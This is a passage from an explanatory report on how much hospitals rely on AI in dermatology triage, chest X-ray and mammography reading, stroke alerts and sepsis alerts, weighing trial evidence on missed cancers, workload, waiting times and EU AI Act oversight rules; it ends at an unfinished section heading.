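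| Per 1,000 patients | With second read | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Patients DERM would discharge | 217 | 217 |
| Second reads | 217 | 0 |
| Image reviews by trust dermatologists | 861 | 783 |
| All image reviews by dermatologists | 1,078 | 783 |
| Discharged, of the 217 | 171 | 217 |
| Kept for further care, of the 217 | 46 | 0 |
| Cancers missed, of 60 | 1.2 | 3 |

Trust dermatologists also discharge some of the other 783 patients, the same number under both arrangements. If DERM discharged 30% of patients, as NHS England expects, the differences in reviews and discharges would be about 40% larger.

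The estimate of missed cancers is the least certain part. The table implies that autonomous use misses 1.8 more cancers per 1,000 patients. The seven cancers in the four-site evaluation work out to 0.7 per 1,000, and the Salford rate would give 2.8. Edge Health's data include 59 melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas, the more dangerous skin cancers, labeled benign among 29,778 cases, or 2 per 1,000. All three counts leave out cancers that both DERM and the second reader missed.

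The second read adds 295 image reviews per 1,000 patients, so each extra cancer it finds takes roughly 100 to 400 reviews. It also leads to clinic visits and biopsies for people who turn out to be healthy. Whether this is a good use of dermatologists' time depends on what they would do otherwise. In 2018, 23% of melanoma diagnoses came from routine GP referrals, and by 2024 the average routine wait in dermatology was 17 weeks. If dermatologists used the time to see routine patients sooner, they might find more cancers than the second read does. At University Hospitals of Leicester, having fewer face-to-face visits for urgent cases did lead to more for routine ones, although DERM was used with a second read there. Nobody has yet counted the cancers found in those extra routine visits.

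Edge Health's model implies that trust dermatologists save 24 hours per 1,000 patients with a second read and 62 without one. Both figures are relative to seeing every patient face to face, and much of the saving comes simply from using photographs. *Evidence-Based Evolution*, a presentation by Dovey, Skin Analytics' commercial director, gives the capacity freed at Chelsea and Westminster Hospital as 31% with teledermatology alone, 48% with DERM and a second read, and 58% with autonomous DERM. It also gives the discharge rate at West Suffolk as 11% with a second read and 22% without one.

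The effect on waiting times is harder to establish. DERM assesses the images immediately. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust's *West Middlesex University Hospital launches autonomous AI technology* (2025) says patients with benign results often hear the same day, but the discharge letter can take up to two weeks. A letter that takes that long could delay a patient more than the second read would have. NICE still wants services to collect data on waiting times.

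### Objections and replies

DERM's developers and evaluators have little data on dark skin, partly because fewer than 0.5% of skin cancer diagnoses in the UK are in Black and Asian people. DERM missed no melanomas among the 976 lesions on the two darkest of six skin types in Edge Health's data, but with so few lesions, the true miss rate could still be three times the rate for lighter skin. NICE and NHS England therefore want to keep the second read for these patients, so a single clinic can rely on DERM partially for them and purely for others. According to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, the company's platform can send these cases to a clinician automatically, typically 2% to 4% of patients. The company also told NICE that doctors are less accurate on darker skin, so the second read may protect these patients less than it would protect others.

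Another concern is that some lesions are never photographed. A dermatologist who sees a patient in person can examine the rest of the skin and may find a cancer that neither the patient nor the GP had noticed. A dermatologist doing a second read can't do this, because they see only the same photographs. However, clinical experts told NICE that services are currently too busy for full-body checks, so many patients would not get one anyway.

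Discharged patients may also have a skin condition that isn't cancer but still needs treatment. DERM recognizes only a few benign conditions, whereas a dermatologist might diagnose psoriasis and prescribe treatment at the first appointment. Experts worried that such patients would move from the urgent queue to the routine one, which would use up some of the time saved.

Perhaps the most serious weakness is the short follow-up. The four-site evaluation found no sign that second readers had wrongly discharged anyone, but it checked only whether patients came back within six months. Edge Health found 24 lesions for which patients had returned, on average 16 months after DERM and a dermatologist discharged them. Eleven of these lesions were cancers, though some may have developed or changed in the meantime. Discharged patients receive advice on what to watch for, and one hospital planned to text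 them after six months.

Edge Health also proposes a regular audit in which dermatologists review 660 lesions that DERM has cleared. The audit would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in DERM's accuracy at ruling out melanoma from 99.8% to 99%, which would mean five times as many missed melanomas among the lesions it clears. It could easily fail to detect a doubling in that number.

None of these evaluations randomized patients between autonomous discharge and a second read. Southampton Clinical Trials Unit is preparing a study, *REAL-DERM*, that will use the records of at least 200,000 adults to compare both arrangements with services that don't use AI. It won't assign patients to an arrangement, so differences between hospitals in staffing or patients could be mistaken for effects of the second read. A randomized trial would need about 10,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of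 detecting a true difference of 1.2 versus 3 missed cancers per 1,000 patients. The South East refers about 90,000 people a year at the referral rate in Edge Health's model.

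## Reading chest X-rays and mammograms

A hospital that drops the second read of DERM's discharges loses an extra check. But in radiology, the result usually comes from a human reading, and departments have found four ways to pass some of that work to AI.

| Division of the work | What the AI settles by itself | Who reads the image |
|---|---|---|
| AI reorders the queue | Which image comes next | A radiologist reads every image |
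| AI drafts the report | Nothing | A radiologist reads every image and corrects the draft |
| AI replaces one of two readers | Which images get a second reader | One or two radiologists read every image |
| AI clears low-risk images | That the image is normal | Nobody reads the cleared images |

The first three are partial reliance, because a radiologist decides what the image shows and what should happen to the patient. In two of them, though, the AI makes smaller decisions without anyone's approval, about whose images are read first and whose get one reader instead of two. The fourth is pure reliance, in the same escalation-only form as eye screening with LumineticsCore.

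### A place nearer the front

Software can move suspicious chest X-rays up the queue, as it did with the lung scans, and early results were promising. The 2024 review *Evolving and Novel Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Thoracic Imaging* describes an experiment by Nam and colleagues in which reports on critical X-rays took 11 minutes with AI sorting and 56 without it. For urgent but non-critical X-rays, the time fell only from 35 minutes to 31.

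In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (2020), Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues simulated the workload of a university hospital and warned that patients whose disease the software misses could wait dangerously long. One remedy is to move any image to the front of the queue once it has waited a set time, whatever the software found.

These studies measured the time to a report. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, asked whether patients also get a CT scan and a diagnosis sooner. Their randomized trial, LungIMPACT, covered 93,326 chest X-rays that GPs had requested at five NHS trusts in England between July 2023 and December 2024. A program called qXR analyzed every X-ray, and the radiologist or specially trained radiographer writing the report could always see its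 findings. On randomly chosen weekdays, the program also marked suspicious X-rays in the queue so that staff could report them first. The trial therefore measures the effect of prioritizing X-rays and doesn't compare AI with no AI.

| Median time from the X-ray | Without sorting | With sorting |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| To a CT scan, among scans within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
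| To an urgent lung cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the first difference is bigger than chance would explain. Sorting also made no difference to how advanced the cancers were at diagnosis. Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not include sorting when they install AI for this group of patients.

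### Where the thirteen hours went

The 13 hours saved were just over 1% of the 46 days to a diagnosis. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of ten days, so they could not have told a 13-hour difference apart from chance, even if every patient had received a diagnosis that much sooner.

Patients may not have gained even the half day. If a hospital books its CT scans each morning, a report that arrives at 3 p.m. on Tuesday doesn't get the patient a scan any sooner than one that arrives at 4 a.m. on Wednesday, because the booking clerk handles both on Wednesday morning.

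A backlog has the same effect. In April 2025, the median wait for a chest CT in England was 15 days, while the median wait for a report on a GP's chest X-ray was 2 days. Suppose a CT scanner handles 20 patients a day and has 300 on its list. Sorting can move one patient ahead of another, but it doesn't add appointments. If every request arrives half a day sooner and the order stays the same, each patient gets the same slot and spends the half day saved in the X-ray queue waiting for the CT instead.

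An earlier trial by some of the same researchers used no AI but changed the later steps as well. A radiographer reported each X-ray immediately and sent patients with suspicious results for a CT scan the same day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, but the trial included only 49 people with cancer, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In LungIMPACT, by contrast, only 172 patients had a CT scan on the day of the X-ray, split almost evenly between days with and without sorting.

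This also helps explain why AI looked better in some earlier evaluations. After introducing AI, one English trust cut the time from X-ray to CT from 6 days to 3.6, and a Scottish service cut the average time to treatment from 58 days to 51. Both also reorganized their services at the same time, and the Scottish one added a radiologist and administrative staff.

LungIMPACT tested one program in one kind of patient. Sorting may still help where the report is the main delay and someone can act on it at once, such as when an emergency physician is waiting to drain a collapsed lung or a hospital has a stroke team on call. Woznitza and colleagues suggest that, for GP patients in England, any AI alert should lead to an immediate human review and, if the reviewer agrees, a prearranged set of further tests.

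### Drafted reports

The person reading the image can also work faster if AI drafts the report. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) tested drafting and sorting together at Changi General Hospital in Singapore, where radiologists report about 145,000 chest X-rays a year. Eight radiologists first reported 1,054 X-rays in order of arrival without AI. After a four-week break, they reported the same X-rays again after software had sorted them into four levels of urgency and drafted the reports. The software showed each suspected finding with a probability and a heat map over the image. The radiologist had to accept or reject each suspected finding, could add others, and then finalized the report.

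The median time from opening an X-ray to finishing the report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. It fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds for X-rays the software classed as normal, but only from 3 minutes to just under 2 for the 28 it classed as critical. The radiologists had seen all these images before and had no choice about using the tool, so they might save less time in ordinary practice.

The reported fall in mean turnaround time, from 876 minutes to 82, is much harder to interpret. Sridharan and colleagues measured turnaround from the start of the radiologist's session, not from when the patient had the X-ray. If the eight radiologists shared the X-rays equally, each had about 132. Reading these at 2 minutes each would take less than four and a half hours, so the average wait would be a little over two hours. Even at 4 minutes each, the average wait would be about four and a half hours,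 far short of the nearly 15 hours recorded. Most of the 876 minutes must therefore have another cause, probably that the first session used the hospital's live queue, in which X-rays kept arriving, while the second used stored images that were all available from the start.

A comparison within the second session shows the effect of sorting more clearly. The median critical X-ray had a report 19 minutes into the session, and the median normal one had a report after 64 minutes. Without AI, urgency had made no significant difference to how soon an X-ray was reported.

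The study didn't measure whether the faster reports were correct. The radiologists did more than sign the drafts, because they removed at least one of the AI's findings in 47% of cases. They added a missed finding in only 3%. This could mean that the AI missed very little, or that radiologists examine a finding on the screen more critically than they search an apparently normal image. Twelve seconds isn't long for such a search, and experiments have shown that wrong AI advice can mislead radiologists.

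AI support, including drafting, doesn't always save time. Sridharan and colleagues cite a randomized trial by Hwang and colleagues in which AI support for chest X-rays made no significant difference to efficiency in emergency patients. They also cite a study by Wenderott and colleagues in which prostate MRI examinations took longer to process with AI.

### Normal X-rays that nobody reads

ChestLink, a program from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, issues a final report by itself when it classifies a chest X-ray as normal with high confidence. Radiologists report the rest. Oxipit obtained European certification for this use in 2022.

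*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) compared the program's results on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals with the judgment of three chest radiologists. The program would have cleared 130 X-rays, of which 120 were normal and ten were abnormal, including one with a critical finding. Its sensitivity for any abnormality was 99.1%, compared with 72.3% for the hospital radiologists' original reports. But it achieved this by passing on nearly every X-ray. It cleared only 28% of the normal ones, and a radiologist who called so many images abnormal would be of little use.

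In primary care, where patients are healthier, the program could clear more. *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (Keski-Filppula et al., 2022) tested Oxipit's software on 9,579 X-rays from Oulu in Finland. It correctly cleared 1,692 (18%) and wrongly cleared nine. Two radiologists who checked these nine found mostly minor changes, such as a slightly enlarged heart, and nothing critical. Both studies used old X-rays that had already been reported, so they only estimate the effect autonomous reporting would have in use.

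The time the program saves depends on how long radiologists would otherwise spend on the X-rays it clears. At the Danish rate, it would clear 85 of every 1,000. If radiologists spend 2 minutes on each, the department saves almost three hours. If they already have AI drafts and spend 12 seconds on each normal X-ray, as in Singapore, it saves 17 minutes. Good drafts can therefore save radiologists most of the time they would save by leaving these X-rays unread. But patients may still wait two days for a radiologist to do a 12-second reading. Under pure reliance, a patient with a normal X-ray would get the result almost at once, which could spare them some anxiety, though delay is also least dangerous for these patients.

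The LungIMPACT trial gives some idea of what a human reader adds. Of the 558 people in the trial who turned out to have lung cancer, 22 had an X-ray that qXR classed as normal and the human reader classed as abnormal. Their median time to diagnosis was 50 days. When both qXR and the reader had classed the X-ray as normal, the median was 177 days, which suggests how long the 22 might have waited without a reader. In another 53 people with cancer, the reader made the error, reporting the X-ray as normal when qXR had found something abnormal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days.

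These figures don't apply directly to ChestLink, which Oxipit set to clear only the safest images. qXR is a decision-support program, and "abnormal" in this analysis could mean any finding, including one unrelated to the cancer. Reviewing every disagreement would also be a lot of work. The AI's findings differed from the report in 30% of the X-rays. Experts checked 26,505 of these and found nothing to act on in about four out of five.

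### One radiologist instead of two

Few women who attend breast screening have cancer, and European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram. This means screening takes a lot of radiologists' time, but also that they could spend less time on it and every image would still be read.

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) took this approach with about 106,000 women. According to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*, the trial randomly assigned women at four sites to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software estimated the risk from each mammogram and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms, and two read the high-risk ones. Radiologists decided whom to call back for further tests, so the AI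 alone never gave a woman the all-clear.

*Unveiling the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the interim results from the first 80,033 women. With AI, the reading workload was 44% lower and screening found 20% more cancers. Double reading takes 2,000 readings per 1,000 women, so a 44% reduction saves 880 readings. Each mammogram read by one radiologist instead of two saves one reading, so close to nine in ten mammograms had a single reader (ignoring any further discussion of difficult cases). The reduction can't exceed 50% if a human still reads every image.

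Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. They mainly examined interval cancers, which are found after a negative screening result and before the next appointment. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* cites estimates that 20% to 30% of these cancers were already detectable on the previous mammogram. Over two years, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard double reading group. This 12% reduction amounts to only about 11 cancers and was not statistically significant. The trial did meet its aim of ruling out a meaningful increase.

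ICT&Health also reports 16% fewer invasive interval cancers, 21% fewer large ones and 27% fewer of aggressive subtypes. Each group had fewer than 100 interval cancers, so these reductions are encouraging but imprecise.

Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here means the share found at screening out of all the cancers found either at screening or in the following two years. If *d* is the number found at screening per 1,000 women and *i* the number of interval cancers, then:

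sensitivity = d/(d + i), and so d = i × sensitivity/(1 − sensitivity)

With AI, screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. That is 1.4 more per 1,000, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared in the next two years, so most of the additional cancers would not have caused symptoms in that time. Some would probably have shown up at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those leads to unnecessary treatment. Results from the women's next screening could help distinguish the two groups, because cancers that radiologists merely found earlier should be missing from the later count.

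### Mammograms without a reader

To save more than half of the readings, a screening program has to leave some mammograms unread by radiologists. The Spanish trial AITIC tested this approach in Córdoba. Software from ScreenPoint Medical, whose Transpara program was also used in the MASAI trial, sorted the mammograms by risk. Low-risk mammograms were automatically labeled normal, and two radiologists read the others with AI support, as OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* explains.

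Each of the 31,301 women's exams in the trial was read both under the AI strategy and by ordinary double reading, according to ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*. About two-thirds of exams needed no radiologist under the AI strategy, Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The trial's abstract, reproduced on cancer.fr, gives the other main results.

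| | MASAI | AITIC |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk mammograms | One radiologist | No radiologist |
| Other mammograms | Two radiologists | Two radiologists |
| Reading workload | 44% lower (interim) | 63.6% lower |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 with AI, 5.0 without | 7.3 with AI, 6.3 without |
| False alarms or recalls | Same specificity | 14.8% more recalls |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 with AI, 1.76 without | Not comparable |

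Radiologists can find more cancers while reading fewer mammograms, probably because the third they still read contains most of the cancers and the AI's marks help radiologists find them. The net increase of 1 per 1,000 is the number of additional cancers found among the mammograms that radiologists read, minus any that ordinary double reading found among those labeled low-risk.

The AI strategy failed to keep the rise in the recall rate, the share of women called back for further tests, within the limit the researchers had set. The problem was confined to ordinary two-dimensional mammography, where AI found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women but raised recalls by 1.3 percentage points. Among the 17,333 women who had this exam, that comes to about 28 more cancers and 225 more recalls, or eight more recalls for each additional cancer. With tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast,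 detection and recalls stayed about the same and the workload fell by 65.5%. A clinic with tomosynthesis could therefore save radiologists' time without calling back more women, while a clinic with ordinary mammography would find more cancers but also have more false alarms.

No woman in AITIC depended on the AI alone, because every exam also had ordinary double reading, and the radiologists could still find a cancer that the AI would have missed. This was a sensible way to protect the women, but it means the trial can't show how many interval cancers appear when nobody reads the low-risk images. MASAI can't show this either, because a radiologist read all of them. The evidence for pure reliance in breast screening is therefore weaker than the evidence for replacing one of two readers, even though AITIC saved more work.

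### Reading time and the patient's wait

The workload percentages measure the number of readings, not how many days a woman waits for her result. A program that needs half as many readings can use the time saved to clear a backlog, and women then get their results sooner. If it instead employs fewer radiologists or gives them other work, the wait may not change.

Under pure reliance, a woman with a low-risk mammogram no longer has to wait for a radiologist to read it, so a clinic could in principle give her the result before she leaves. Under MASAI's arrangement, she still has to wait for one radiologist, but no longer for a second.

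Women with a suspicious mammogram gain less from either arrangement, because a radiologist has to read the image and the women then need an appointment for more tests. More recalls could lengthen the wait for that appointment. A program that screens 20,000 women a year with ordinary mammography would need about 260 more appointments a year at the rate seen in AITIC. Radiologists often do these tests themselves, so they would spend some of the time they save on reading on testing women who turn out to be healthy. As with chest X-rays and the CT scanner, how much patients gain depends on whether the program moves the saved time to the step that delays them.

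### What European law requires

Sweden and Spain are members of the European Union, whose AI Act contains a rule on human oversight that seems relevant to unread images. The rule, Article 14, applies to "high-risk" AI, which includes medical devices that an independent body must assess before they go on sale. *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, a briefing by the law firm Taylor Wessing, notes that the vast majority of AI medical devices fall into this group and gives diagnostic imaging software as an example.

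The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires manufacturers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The safeguards must be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override the output or stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias.

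None of this obliges a radiologist to read each image. The article's reference to a system's "level of autonomy" implies that some high-risk systems will act with little human involvement. The article does require people to confirm individual results in one case, when a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical traits. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have verified it, with some exceptions for police and border control. The legislators did not extend this rule to medical images.

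Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, "as appropriate and proportionate", but doesn't say that they must examine every case. A screening program could probably comply if radiologists can open any mammogram the AI has cleared, regularly check a sample, compare interval cancers with the AI's earlier risk scores and change the threshold when they find a problem. The argument against this is that overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the output "in any particular situation", and a radiologist can hardly reverse a result that they never see. Article 14 doesn't yet apply to medical devices, so neither interpretation has been tested.

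The ability to stop the system may be the hardest requirement to meet in practice. With AITIC's reduction in workload, 1,000 women need about 730 readings instead of 2,000. If the program cut its staff to match and then had to switch off the AI, it would immediately need nearly three times as much reading time, and women would wait longer for their results until it found more radiologists. A hospital that wants to be able to switch off the AI therefore has to keep some of the capacity that the AI was supposed to save, or have an agreement with someone who can provide it.

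Article 14 will start to apply to medical devices on August 2, 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The original date was August 2, 2027, but a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed it by a year. The amendments took effect in July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Even then, the rule will exempt systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly after the starting date, according to the provision reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. Many European hospitals are public, but it is unclear from the provision whether they count as public authorities.

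The rules could change again before 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making the EU's medical device regulations the main framework for AI devices, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. The Omnibus kept devices fully within the AI Act, despite manufacturers' hopes, but the Commission's proposal is still under discussion. The European Parliament plans to vote on revising the device regulations in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

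## Emergency alerts for stroke and sepsis

Faster reports on routine chest X-rays did little for patients in the LungIMPACT trial, partly because patients still had to wait for the next step. In an emergency, staff are ready to act at once, and a patient can lose brain tissue or a kidney if treatment is delayed by minutes. Hospitals now use AI to watch for emergencies, particularly stroke and sepsis. The AI raises an alert and a clinician decides how to respond, so this is partial reliance.

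### An alert while the radiologist is still reading

Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery in the brain. If the artery is large, a specialist can often thread a device up from the groin and pull the clot out, a procedure called thrombectomy. *Time to Endovascular Treatment and Clinical Outcome in Acute Ischemic Stroke* reports that among 423 patients with a large blocked artery, each additional 15 minutes between the first symptoms and the start of the procedure was associated with about 9% lower odds of living independently three months later.

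*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes how four Houston hospitals used a program from Viz.ai. Every patient with a suspected stroke had a plain CT scan, followed at once by a CT angiogram, which uses dye to show the arteries. The scanner sent the images to the program, which looked for a blockage and returned a result in under five minutes on average. If the program found one, it sent a phone alert to everyone on the stroke team. They could view the images and message each other in the same app while the usual reading of the scan went on.

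The program sends the alert without anyone's approval, so it decides whom to interrupt. But it can't start a thrombectomy or rule one out. If it misses a blockage, a physician still reads the scan, and the patient is no worse off than without the program, as long as the team doesn't take the lack of an alert as a sign that there is no blockage.

The alert can save time because a specialist may look at the scan sooner, and because the people who prepare for the procedure can all start at the same time instead of each waiting for a call from the person before them.

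### Eleven minutes in Houston

Stroke centers are always trying to get faster, partly because their accreditation depends on it. Comparing the months before and after a hospital installs AI can therefore make the AI seem responsible for improvements that would have happened anyway. To avoid this, Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues switched on the alerts at one hospital at a time, about six weeks apart, so that hospitals with and without alerts were treating patients in the same months. They chose the order at random, except that the academic center went last because its many trainees needed more preparation. The trial ran from January 2021 to February 2022 and included 243 patients who arrived through the emergency department and had a thrombectomy.

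The median time from arrival to the start of the procedure was 100 minutes without alerts and 88 minutes with them. After adjustment for age, sex and stroke severity, the difference was 11.2 minutes (confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). Most of the time saving came after the scan had begun, when an alert could make a difference. Patients did not get clot-dissolving drugs significantly sooner, perhaps because doctors can decide whether to give them from the plain scan, before the program has analyzed the angiogram.

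Also allowing for gradual improvement over the months hardly changed the estimate, but it widened the confidence interval to between half a minute and 22 minutes. The trial is good evidence that the hospitals saved time, but only weak evidence of how much. It also can't separate the algorithm's effect from the app's, because the phone images and group messaging arrived on the same day as the alerts. Staff may have worked faster simply because their colleagues could now see what they were doing.

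Three months later, 42% of the patients treated with alerts were living independently, compared with 32% of the others, but this difference could easily be due to chance. If saving 15 minutes raises the odds of living independently by 9%, saving 11.2 minutes should raise the share of independent patients from 32% to about 33.6%. A trial would need roughly 14,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that increase, far more than this trial had.

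Deaths fell by much more, from 31% to 13%, but an eleven-minute difference is unlikely to explain this. Fewer patients in the alert group had a blocked internal carotid artery, and fewer had a serious bleed after the procedure, though chance could explain both differences. *Automated Emergent Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Using Viz.ai Software* (Sarhan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) combined this trial with 11 observational studies. Treatment was faster with the software, but deaths, bleeding and independence at 90 days did not differ significantly.

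Another program, Brainomix 360 Stroke, had a similar effect in western Sweden. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* covers 970 thrombectomy patients and reports that the median time from scan to procedure fell from 47 minutes to 35. This was a before-and-after comparison, which has the weakness that the Houston trial was designed to avoid. Alerts don't always save time. In a study by Savage and colleagues, cited in the review *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, software that flagged bleeding in the brain made no difference to how soon radiologists reported the scans.

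### Patients who have to change hospitals

In England, nearly three-quarters of stroke patients go first to their nearest hospital, which usually can't do thrombectomies. Staff there have to notice the blockage and arrange a transfer. An alert could save more time at these hospitals than in Houston's big stroke centers, because a small hospital may have no specialist available to read the scan.

In *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England*, Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues followed 26 hospitals that introduced Brainomix, an imaging AI. Patients transferred for a thrombectomy spent a median of 128 minutes at the first hospital when doctors had used the AI and 192 minutes when they hadn't. The share of all stroke patients who got a thrombectomy rose from 2.3% to 4.6% at these hospitals, and from 1.6% to 2.6% at the other 81 in the country.

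These differences are large, but doctors had used the AI for only 54% of patients, and those patients were better candidates for a thrombectomy anyway because they had more severe strokes and less disability beforehand. At some hospitals, doctors may have had to send scans to the software by hand, and a doctor who already suspects a large clot is more likely to do so. After adjusting for such differences, the odds of a thrombectomy were 57% higher with AI by one method and 29% higher by another. The comparison between hospitals could understate the AI's effect, because 69% of the other hospitals had also started using stroke AI by the end. Four of the authors worked for Brainomix, although an independent team did the analysis.

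England adopted the software before these results were available. All its stroke centers had it by summer 2024, according to NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025).

*CATalyze-AI* (Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026), a Catalan study, had a less encouraging result. It compared 129 patients transferred from two small hospitals before an AI program was introduced with 136 transferred afterward. A neurologist at the main stroke center assessed each patient by video and decided on the transfer. The program could estimate from the plain scan whether a large artery was blocked, and the researchers hoped neurologists would send likely cases on without waiting for an angiogram.

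The neurologists did not request transfers any faster. The median time from arrival to the transfer request was 59 minutes before the alerts were introduced and 61 minutes after, with no significant difference after adjustment. The share of patients who had an angiogram at the small hospital rose from 28% to 81%, mostly because angiograms had become easier to get. Patients reached thrombectomy about half an hour sooner, probably because fewer of them needed another scan at the main center.

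The neurologists' position is understandable, because the program gave them only a "high" or "low" probability from the plain scan, with no way to check it. Among the transferred patients with a prediction, 61 went on to have a thrombectomy, and the program had put 20 of them in the low group. The neurologists also had less to gain from the AI than doctors in a hospital with no specialist, since they could already see the images and talk to the patient without it.

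| Study | What it compared | Time measured | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues | Four hospitals with staggered start dates | Arrival to thrombectomy | 100 minutes | 88 minutes |
| The Swedish study | Before and after | Scan to thrombectomy | 47 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Nagaratnam and colleagues | Patients with and without AI use | Arrival to departure from the first hospital | 192 minutes | 128 minutes |
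| Olive-Gadea and colleagues | Before and after | Arrival to transfer request | 59 minutes | 61 minutes |

### From a sepsis alert to an antibiotic

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics improve the chances of survival, but the first signs, such as a fast pulse or slight confusion, have many other causes. No single scan shows sepsis, so the software has to monitor the patient's record for a pattern in vital signs, blood tests and medical history.

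The best-known machine-learning system for sepsis is TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), developed at Johns Hopkins. When the predicted risk is high enough, TREWS displays an alert in the patient's record. A clinician opens it, examines the patient or the chart, and either confirms that sepsis is likely or dismisses the alert. If the clinician orders an antibiotic, a pharmacist prepares it and a nurse gives it. TREWS can shorten the time before someone considers sepsis, but the steps after that are unchanged.

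At five hospitals over two years, physicians or other qualified providers evaluated 89% of the sepsis alerts, a high rate for such software. When they confirmed an alert within three hours, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter than for other patients with sepsis.

Adams and colleagues (2022) then examined deaths in a study that covered more than 590,000 patient encounters, according to the review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. The main analysis included 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before any antibiotic. After adjustment, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours. Medical Xpress (2022) reports a difference of 4.5 points among patients whom the system also flagged as high risk. It adds that several of the researchers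 had financial ties to Bayesian Health, which sells the system.

### Why quick confirmation can mislead

All these patients had an alert, but the study compared them by how their clinicians responded, which may depend on the patient. A clinician confirms the alert quickly when a patient has a fever, low blood pressure and obvious pneumonia. If the patient is frail, has no fever and was already confused last week, the clinician may wait for more tests. The second patient may be more likely to die whatever the software does.

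Suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis get an alert that has no effect. The diagnosis is clear for 600 of them, and 12% of these patients die. It is unclear for the other 400, and 20% of them die. Clinicians confirm 80% of the clear cases within three hours, but 30% of the unclear ones.

| | Clear cases | Unclear cases | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed within three hours | 480 | 120 | 82 | 13.6% |
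| Not confirmed in time | 120 | 280 | 70 | 17.6% |

Mortality is four percentage points lower in the first group, even though the alert saved nobody. Adams and colleagues adjusted for the severity and presentation of the illness, which should remove some of this bias. But medical records contain little information about how puzzling a patient seemed to the clinician at the bedside or how busy the ward was. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if clinicians respond faster to the patients who look closest to death.

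The faster antibiotics are even harder to interpret. A clinician who believes that a patient has sepsis will confirm the alert and order an antibiotic, and one who doesn't will do neither. Confirmed alerts would therefore be associated with faster antibiotics even if clinicians had reached that belief without TREWS.

### Sepsis alerts in trials

A randomized trial avoids this problem by comparing everyone who could get an alert with everyone who couldn't. Such trials are rare for machine learning. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review of 11 studies, found only one, from a single center in Thailand. With the alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of reaching the emergency department, compared with about 60% under usual care. By three hours, the gap had narrowed to 5.5 percentage points.

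An alert's apparent benefit can depend on the measure. In another Thai study, *The Ramathibodi early warning score as a sepsis screening tool*, staff used a simpler score to trigger the alert. The share of patients treated within an hour rose from 61.4% to 79.5%, but the median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 minutes to 45, a difference that could be due to chance. Most patients were already getting antibiotics within the hour, so the typical patient had little to gain. The alert may have helped mainly by speeding up treatment that would otherwise have come just after the hour. Mortality at 28 days did not differ significantly.

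The best evidence that an alert can save lives comes from a much simpler one that uses no machine learning. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi et al., 2025) tested the alert by switching it on in 45 wards at five Saudi hospitals in random order. It went off when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Among about 60,000 patients, the adjusted risk of dying in the hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert. A developer who wants to show that a complex model is worth having should therefore compare it with a simple rule like this one.

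### The time that false alarms take

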